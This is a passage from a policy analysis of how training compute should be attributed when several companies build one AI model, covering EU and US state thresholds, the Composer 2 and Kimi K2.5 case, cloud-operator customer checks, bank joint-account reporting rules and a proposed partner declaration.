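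B doesn't necessarily become a frontier developer, because SB 53's definition also depends on how much compute "the person has used", and B itself performed only 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A court could add A's share, but the argument for doing so is weaker than when partners train together, since A had finished before B started and the clause seems meant partly to protect people who modify a finished model. If the court counts only B's own operations, the model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer, because A's version was below the threshold when A stopped.

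Illinois has no such clause, so a court there could more easily treat a modifier as having trained the whole model. But it could also require the modifier's own training to exceed 10²⁶ operations.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. If the base model was below 10²⁶ FLOP, the later fine-tuning wouldn't have counted, so the bill would not have covered A and B's model.

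### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor's coding model Composer 2 was reportedly built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, with Cursor adding most of the compute afterwards. The reported base model is easy to believe, since Cursor has stated that the next version, Composer 2.5, started from a Moonshot model. Cursor's share of the compute is harder for outsiders to check, because only Cursor knows how much training it did. A company that wants credit for its model has a commercial reason to emphasise its share of the work, but under the one-third rule the same claim makes it the provider.

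That conclusion doesn't require any figure in FLOP. If Cursor added more than half of the total compute, it used more than Moonshot had, and therefore well over a third of Moonshot's compute. Cursor would then be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, while Moonshot would remain the provider of Kimi K2.5.

The compute matters for systemic risk. A rough estimate for the base uses 32 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, including those for Kimi K2, the earlier model that Moonshot continued training:

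6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table shows the totals for two possible divisions of the work.

| Base model's share of the total | Added by Cursor | Total for Composer 2 | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes, narrowly | No |
| One quarter | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

On these figures, Composer 2 probably exceeds the EU threshold for systemic risk even though Kimi K2.5 does not, and Cursor would have to notify the Commission. The guidelines discuss systemic risk in modified models only where the original model already had it, but including the base model's compute leads to the same result. A 15% error in the first row's estimate could bring the total below 10²⁵. The second row leaves much more room for error.

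The kind of training could also affect the one-third test. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes to the model's attempts at tasks, and it isn't clear how many of those operations "directly" update the weights. But if Cursor added three times the base model's compute, only a ninth of that addition would have to count to reach one third of the base model's compute.

Composer 2 would probably not be a frontier model under California's SB 53, whether or not Cursor inherits Moonshot's compute. To bring the total to 10²⁶ FLOP, Cursor would have had to add about 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 times the estimate for the base model.

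### Handing over a model below the threshold

Two companies could plan a handover to avoid a compute threshold. The first stops training just below the threshold and passes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, to the second, which continues the run. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the same problem for a single developer that extends its own model in two stages, each below the threshold but together above it. With two companies, it is also unclear which one is responsible.

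They recommend adding later training to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether it happens in one stage or several. They took this figure from research on how a language model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. Because the error varies by around 1% anyway, they look for an improvement of at least 2%, which takes about 14.4% more compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

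A limit of this kind would exempt ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, far too many for a regulator to track. But a detectable improvement isn't necessarily dangerous, and the paper cites a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

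Casper and colleagues focus on where the resources came from. They would exempt open models that a developer obtained for free, partly because records of their development are often inconsistent, but would count bought or privately shared resources. Formal partners count as one developer, so a checkpoint passed between them wouldn't be exempt even if it had been publicly released.

The table applies these proposals and the EU rule to two handovers, using a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In both, A releases its checkpoint openly and B continues training it.

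| Rule | A uses 6 × 10²⁴, B adds 6 × 10²⁴ | A uses 9 × 10²⁴, B adds 2 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| EU, B works for itself | B is the provider of a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Total of 1.1 × 10²⁵, but no new provider |
| EU, B works on A's behalf | A is the provider, with 1.2 × 10²⁵ | A is the provider, with 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Casper and colleagues, no partnership | B counts 6 × 10²⁴ | B counts 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Casper and colleagues, formal partnership | The partners count 1.2 × 10²⁵ | The partners count 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
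| Pistillo and Villalobos' 15% limit | The model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ | The model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The EU rule deals well with an even split, since B adds far more than a third. It works less well when A does most of the training. If A stops just below 10²⁵ and B adds just under a third, they can reach almost 1.33 × 10²⁵ without either becoming the provider of a model above the threshold. Further handovers would extend this if each company compared its work with the version it received. After k handovers, the possible total would approach:

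10²⁵ × (4/3)ᵏ

Two handovers would allow nearly 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and eight would allow nearly 10²⁶. Coordinating that many companies would be difficult, and the Commission could decide that the later ones were working on A's behalf or had changed the model significantly. Under SB 53, if a court counted only the compute each company had used, two companies could train a model with almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the threshold, through a single handover without either becoming a frontier developer.

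The 15% limit would catch the second handover in the table, because B adds 22% of A's compute. But the limit determines only what to count, not who has the duties. The EU could close the gap by making a modifier the provider whenever its work takes a model past 10²⁵, even if it added less than a third. It could apply this rule only to modifications above 15%, to avoid burdening someone who lightly fine-tunes a model just below the threshold.

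B could also train a new model on text that A's model generated, instead of building on its weights. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train A's model wouldn't count toward the new model's total. Pistillo and Villalobos would apply the legal duties to the new model whenever A's model was above the threshold, however little compute the new model took.

### The objection that nobody can do the accounts

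Some critics doubt that anyone can keep such accounts. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that several parties increasingly train a model in stages. One may pay for pre-training, another for fine-tuning on examples and a third for reinforcement learning. They ask how much a developer has spent if it fine-tunes a model for $10 million after another company spent $40 million pre-training it. They would base legal duties on revenue instead, because it is easier to measure and a company with high revenue can afford to comply.

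The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published the article. The firm invests in technology companies, including the kind of startup that would have to comply with these laws, so it has a financial interest in keeping such startups out of scope. That is a reason to check which parts of the argument apply to compute, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Appenzeller and Perault's argument is mostly about money. They estimate that the final training run behind one small DeepSeek model cost under $1,000, while all the research behind it and the models it drew on may have cost nearly $1 billion. Regulators who set a cost threshold would have to choose between such figures. Compute is easier to define, because regulators can leave out failed experiments and research, as the EU does, and estimate the rest from parameters and tokens. Appenzeller and Perault object to compute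 thresholds mainly because they become outdated, and mention that they are hard to calculate only in the article's conclusion.

In the article's example, if both companies spent the money on compute at the same price, the second added 25% of the original compute. That is below the EU rule's one-third threshold, so the second company doesn't become a provider.

The objection is stronger when a developer combines several models with separate training histories. The EU guidelines would add together the compute behind all the weights, but the developer may have no reliable figures for some of them. Appenzeller and Perault reasonably ask how a small company would get data from the other companies. The EU's fallback limits solve this problem only for the one-third test and don't provide the figures missing from a cumulative total. A revenue threshold would avoid that calculation, but lawmakers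 would still have to decide whether to count the revenue of the company that trained the base model, the one that finished the model, or both.

### Telling an agreement from a coincidence

When one company builds on another's open model, a regulator may need to know whether the two planned this together. Under Casper and colleagues' proposal, the base model's compute counts if the companies have a formal partnership, and may not count otherwise. Under the EU rule, if an agreement shows that the second company was working on the first's behalf, the first is the provider of the finished model, however much compute the second added.

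A contract to exchange checkpoints would settle the question, but companies trying to avoid a threshold might not write one. A regulator could look for other evidence:

- **Early access.** B received the weights before the public did, or reserved chips for the second stage before A had announced the model.
- **An unfinished run.** A stopped well short of its planned number of tokens, just below the threshold, and B carried on with the same data and settings.
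- **Private training files.** A gave B the optimiser state, the running record that the training software uses to adjust the weights. Developers need it to resume a run smoothly but often leave it out of a public release.
- **Shared rewards.** A receives part of B's revenue, a copy of the improved weights or rights to use them.

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. A company may give customers early access for commercial reasons, and a developer may stop training because it has run out of money. If A released the finished model months earlier and many unrelated companies have since modified it, that is evidence against a joint plan. Moonshot offered Kimi K2.5 to everyone, so Cursor's use of it is weak evidence of a joint plan. Even a commercial licence between them would show only that Cursor had permission to use the model.

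The reports that Casper and colleagues propose would help, because a developer would have to explain how each stage of its work relied on open resources. A regulator could then compare B's report with A's and ask both companies for their messages and chip reservations. Regulators in New York and Illinois have an advantage because their laws cover a "group of persons acting in concert" and don't require a formal partnership, but they would still have to prove that the companies had acted together.

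A rule could reduce the need for proof by presuming that two companies are partners if one gave the other private access to a model before its release and the other then added more than 15% to the model's compute. The companies could rebut this presumption by showing that they made their training plans independently. The rule would catch some ordinary customers at first, but it should be easier for them to produce their own plans than for a regulator to uncover a secret agreement.

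## What should a cloud operator count toward each customer?

A cloud operator that hosts a joint run knows a lot about its own machines. But it normally doesn't see the contracts between the partners, which contain most of what distinguishes a joint run from an ordinary one.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud operators act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. Operators would keep records on their largest customers, check what those customers report about their training, and cut off any that break the rules. The proposal mostly addresses a single developer that might spread its work over several accounts, and doesn't explain how to attribute the compute of a run that several developers share.

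### What the operator can see

The table lists the records that Heim and colleagues describe, with what each could reveal about a joint run.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as names, addresses and logins | Who opened the account and where its users are | Customers can falsify many of them |
| Billing records of chips and hours | The most compute the account could have used | They don't show how many models it trained, or for whom |
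| Power use and network traffic between machines | Whether two clusters are working on the same task | Customers can disguise the pattern, at some cost in speed |
| Measurements from the chips | How much of their top speed the chips reach | Only some operators collect them |
| Code, data and settings | What the customer is training | Operators normally can't inspect them |

The billing records are the hardest to falsify, and they are enough to identify the few customers that matter. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The hardware formula gives about 38,000 with the peak speed the Commission uses for that chip. Either way, very few customers rent that many chips at once.

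Telling training apart from other work is less certain. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI workloads from chip measurements, and in one test it identified the type of model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves under controlled conditions, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

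A cloud operator can't tell from any measurement who will hold the weights, who can block a release or whether one partner is repaying another for the chips. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip, will eventually let customers prove facts about a run without revealing their code. Customers might then be able to prove which data went into a model, but the technique wouldn't reveal an agreement between two companies.

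### What the Commerce Department proposed

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report certain large training runs. The identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order on cyberattacks, and the training reports came from Executive Order 14110. When the department first asked for comments in 2021, companies replied that they had no uniform set of customer data, although most collected an email address and a payment method.

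The proposed text, as copied in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, defines a customer as any party, including a joint venture or group, that contracts with the operator for an account. The operator would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it.

These questions cover who owns the customer, but not who its partners are. If A and B each open an account, the operator learns who owns A and who owns B, but not that the two are training a model together. If they form a joint company, the operator has to find out who owns it. But if the company had five equal investors, each would own only 20%, and the operator would identify only those with substantial control.

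The operator would also have to record two items on the department's list that could be more revealing, the source of the money for an account and the internet addresses of the people who used it. These records might show that B paid A's bills or that B's engineers logged in to A's account. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a law firm's analysis, points out that banks' identity rules have no such requirements.

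The proposal also covered resellers, which rent capacity from an operator and rent it out again. An operator may know only the reseller, even if the reseller's customers are training the model. American resellers would have had the same duties as other cloud companies. Foreign resellers would have had to run their own identity checks, and the American operator would have had to stop doing business with any foreign reseller that it knew had failed to correct problems.

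The operator would have had to report any transaction that it knew could allow a foreign person to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The text uses the definition of knowledge from the export-control rules, which includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator couldn't have avoided the duty simply by not asking.

But the rules didn't apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If an American company opened the account and a foreign partner supplied only researchers, the operator might have had nothing to report. If both partners were American, the rules wouldn't have covered them, and their run would have come under the department's separate proposal for developers.

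The cloud proposal hasn't become law, as far as public records show. AGORA lists it as not enacted, and FR Tracker's unofficial page on it, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), listed no final rule in February 2026. A March 2026 presidential notice on govinfo still lists the 2021 order among the measures against cyberattacks, so the department may still have authority for the identity checks. However, it lost the basis for the training reports when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

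### Two accounts and one model

Suppose A and B rent H100s from the same operator for 70 days, each through its own account, and use them to train one model. A rents 30,000 chips and B rents 20,000. At 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

A: 30,000 × (70 × 86,400 seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

B: 20,000 × (70 × 86,400 seconds) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training the model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The operator's top customer tier starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the whole run exceeds the threshold, but neither account does on its own. A will control the weights.

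| Rule | Credited to A | Credited to B | Strictest checks | What the operator must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole count | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | A and B | Are the two accounts training the same model, and is anyone else a partner? |
| Pro rata count | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | Nobody | Nothing, if the shares follow the chips |
| Control rule | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0 | A | Who will decide on release, and does the contract confirm it? |
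| Single-developer rule | Joint record of 1.2 × 10²⁶ | The same record | The partnership | Who belongs to the partnership, and who answers for it? |

An operator that asks no questions counts pro rata by default, because its billing system adds up each account separately. To apply any other rule, the operator must learn that the accounts belong together, either from someone else or through its own investigation.

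When the partners all use one operator's machines, the operator has a good way to detect a shared training run. For ordinary training, the partners would need a fast connection between their clusters and would normally have to ask the operator for it. Heim and colleagues note that the operator controls the network even when it rents out bare machines and the customer installs all the software. Heavy, regular traffic between the accounts would be good evidence of a shared run, but it wouldn't show whether B was a partner or was just letting A use its spare chips.

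The operator would learn less from network traffic if the partners used the methods of the decentralised runs, which exchange much less data, or if B took over a checkpoint from A. A checkpoint the size of BLOOM would be a single transfer among many.

The operator also needs a reasonable estimate of utilisation. At 60%, A's account alone would come to 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the threshold. At the chips' full theoretical speed, both accounts would exceed it. An operator that assigns customers to tiers by the most compute they could have used will sometimes catch a joint run by accident, but it will also impose strict checks on many customers who trained nothing that large. Measuring utilisation on the chips would avoid this.

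At this rate, the two accounts together pass 10²⁶ on the 59th day, when about five-sixths of the run is over. To complete the checks before training, the operator therefore has to work from how many chips the partners have reserved and for how long.

If everything ran through A's account instead, the operator would credit A with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and place it in the top tier without asking any questions. The compute figure would be correct, but B would be missing from the records even if it directed the training or was due to receive the weights.

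### How banks report cash on joint accounts

American banks have faced a similar problem. They must file a report when a person deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, treats several transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or on behalf of the same person. It also treats all of a bank's domestic branches as a single institution, so a customer can't avoid the report by visiting two of them.

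The Treasury's financial crimes office counts the full amount of a deposit into a joint account toward every holder. In an example from FinCEN (2019), John Smith deposits $12,000 into an account he shares with Jane Smith. The bank lists $12,000 for each of them because both have potential access to the balance. Another part of the form records the cash itself, so the total is $12,000 rather than $24,000.

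If John instead withdraws $12,000, the bank has to list Jane only if it knows that he was also acting for her.

FinCEN treats people who act for a business differently. If Bob Smith deposits $6,000 for a hotel and Lisa Williams deposits $8,000 for it on the same day, the bank lists the hotel at $14,000, Smith at $6,000 and Williams at $8,000. If a cloud operator treated the two accounts this way, it would list the partnership at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, A at 7.2 × 10²⁵ and B at 4.8 × 10²⁵. The bank rules define a "person" to include joint ventures and unincorporated groups, so a partnership could have its own entry without being a company.

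A bank also adds up a person's transactions across different joint accounts. In a question answered on the trade website BankersOnline, Chris deposits $6,000 into an account he shares with Joe, and Joe deposits $5,000 into another that he shares with Brian. The bank must file a report because the deposits on Joe's behalf total $11,000. A cloud operator could use the same method to catch a developer that trains several models just below the threshold, each with a different partner, which the single-developer rule alone would miss.

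The bank rules are less helpful for deciding whether two companies belong together. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can conclude otherwise if the businesses share staff and an address or repeatedly pay each other's expenses. It would then combine a $6,000 deposit by one with a $5,000 deposit by the other and report $11,000.

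A and B might have different owners, offices and employees and still be training one model together, yet they would count as separate under FinCEN's test. A compute rule therefore has to depend on whether the accounts serve the same training run, rather than on whether the companies are independent. It also can't rely only on what the operator learns in the ordinary course of business, as the bank rule does, because the operator may never learn of a partner that has no account.

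Money in a joint account can also be spent only once. After John withdraws the $12,000, Jane can't withdraw it too, whereas A and B can each run a complete copy of the same model. The argument from access is therefore stronger for a partner that receives the weights than for Jane, but it doesn't apply to a partner that receives nothing. A cash report goes to the government and usually doesn't burden the customer, so listing someone unnecessarily does little harm, whereas moving a university into the top tier could delay its other work for months.

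### Supercomputing centres that grant time

A public centre that gives away computer time has no payment details to check, but it may know more about a project than a commercial operator would, as happened with BLOOM. It can easily ask about partners on its application form and make a truthful answer a condition of the grant.

The Commerce Department's rules could have applied even to an American centre that gave computing time away, because the proposed definition of a cloud service included free services. The reason for checking users is the same whether or not they pay.

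The applicant's name is a poor guide to who should get credit for the compute. A large university might hold dozens of grants for unrelated groups, and adding them together could put it in the top tier because of work such as climate simulations. The centre should keep a record of each training run, listing the groups that took part and the hours each used on the run, rather than counting their full grants.

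A centre's own staff may also join the training team, as they did for BLOOM. The centre then both supplies the machines and takes part in the project, so someone outside the project should review its record of the run.

### When the operator is a partner

The conflict is greater for a company that jointly trains a model on its own machines, as SpaceXAI did with Cursor, because the company may have no customer account for its own part of the work. If B in the example were the operator, its customer records would include only A's 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and omit the 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that B supplied, so the model would seem to be well below the threshold.

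Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by classifying its computing as internal or failing to register itself as a customer. The operator would have to open an account for its own projects and meter them as it does its customers' projects. Metering would correct the total, but an operator that wants the model finished has little reason to question its partner's answers or stop the run.

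For operators with close ties to a developer, Heim and colleagues suggest extra reporting to the government, protection for whistleblowers and, if necessary, direct inspections. A regulator could limit these measures to runs in which the operator helps with training or has rights in the model. For ordinary rentals, the operator is independent enough of the developer to do the checking itself.

An operator that also develops models may learn about its competitors' plans from their declarations. SpaceX, for example, rents computing to Anthropic, which competes with SpaceX's own AI business. Such an operator should keep the declarations with compliance staff who don't work on models, or the customer should be able to send them to an independent body instead.

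### A declaration of partners

Heim and colleagues describe a process in which large customers declare what they intend to do with the chips and the operator compares their answers with its measurements. It could be extended to joint runs as follows:

1. Before the operator reserves enough capacity for 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the top tier, the customer declares whether anyone else will take part. At 40% utilisation, this is about 10,000 H100s for a month.
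2. If so, it names every company or institution that will help direct the training, supply computing, data or staff, or receive rights in the model. It also says who will decide on release and whether any of the training will take place elsewhere.
3. The operator verifies the identity of every partner, including those without an account.
4. It gives the run a single identifier and links the partners' accounts to it. It enters the total once and notes each partner's role and contribution.
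5. It compares the total with its billing and network records, and the partners report any new member, change of ownership or increase in the planned compute.

In the example, the operator would record 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the run and link both A and B to it before training began. It would then have the information needed to apply any of the four rules, so it would not have to collect everything again if the law changed. It could also apply the strictest checks to the run without treating B's unrelated projects as equally risky.

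People disagree about how far the operator should trust the answers. i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that operators should be able to rely on customers' certifications about their AI models when deciding what to report. This is reasonable for private contracts, which an operator can't discover by itself, but much less so for chip counts or the traffic between two accounts, because the operator has its own records of both. An operator should be able to rely on a declaration only if it is consistent with those records.

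The procedure would affect few customers, but each would face some expense and delay. Partners may not want to reveal an unannounced project, and a company that contributes only data might object to an identity check by a cloud operator it has never dealt with. Checking foreign partners also raises questions of privacy law. The operator needs to confirm which organisations are involved, but it doesn't have to vet every researcher, which is what the French authorities did for BLOOM.

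### How partners could get around it

If customer A trains a model with a partner, B, the simplest way to keep the compute from counting toward B is to lie about B's involvement. The operator might discover a second account from the traffic, but it has little chance of discovering a partner that supplies only money or researchers and uses A's logins. The contract could let the operator stop the whole run if it found a hidden partner, which would give A a reason to insist that B be declared.

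A shell company could also open the account. Checks on beneficial owners would miss a partner whose only link to the shell company is a contract, but the operator could ask who is paying for the chips and who employs the engineers. A company that rents 30,000 chips but has no staff should arouse suspicion.

It is harder to stop A and B from using two operators. If A rents its chips from one and B from another, neither operator has records of the full 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold just above today's models would discourage this, because the next generation will take about ten times as much compute, so a developer would need more than ten operators to stay below the threshold. But two operators are enough for a model only slightly above the threshold, and the small decentralised runs show that the chips don't all have to be in one place.

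Each operator might still notice a large cluster in constant contact with another company's data centre, because an ordinary training run exchanges little data with the outside world. An operator could also look at how fast a customer is using compute. A's 30,000 chips would need about 98 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so if A left after 70 days, the operator could ask where the model was going next.

The operators would have to compare records to confirm that two clusters belonged to the same run. Heim and colleagues suggest a secure system for this, but warn that sharing customers' information could breach competition law. A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by issuing the run identifiers itself. Each operator would report its share of the compute under the same identifier, and the regulator would add up the shares without showing either company the other's customers. This would work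 if the partners declared the run to both operators, but an undeclared run would have no identifier to match.
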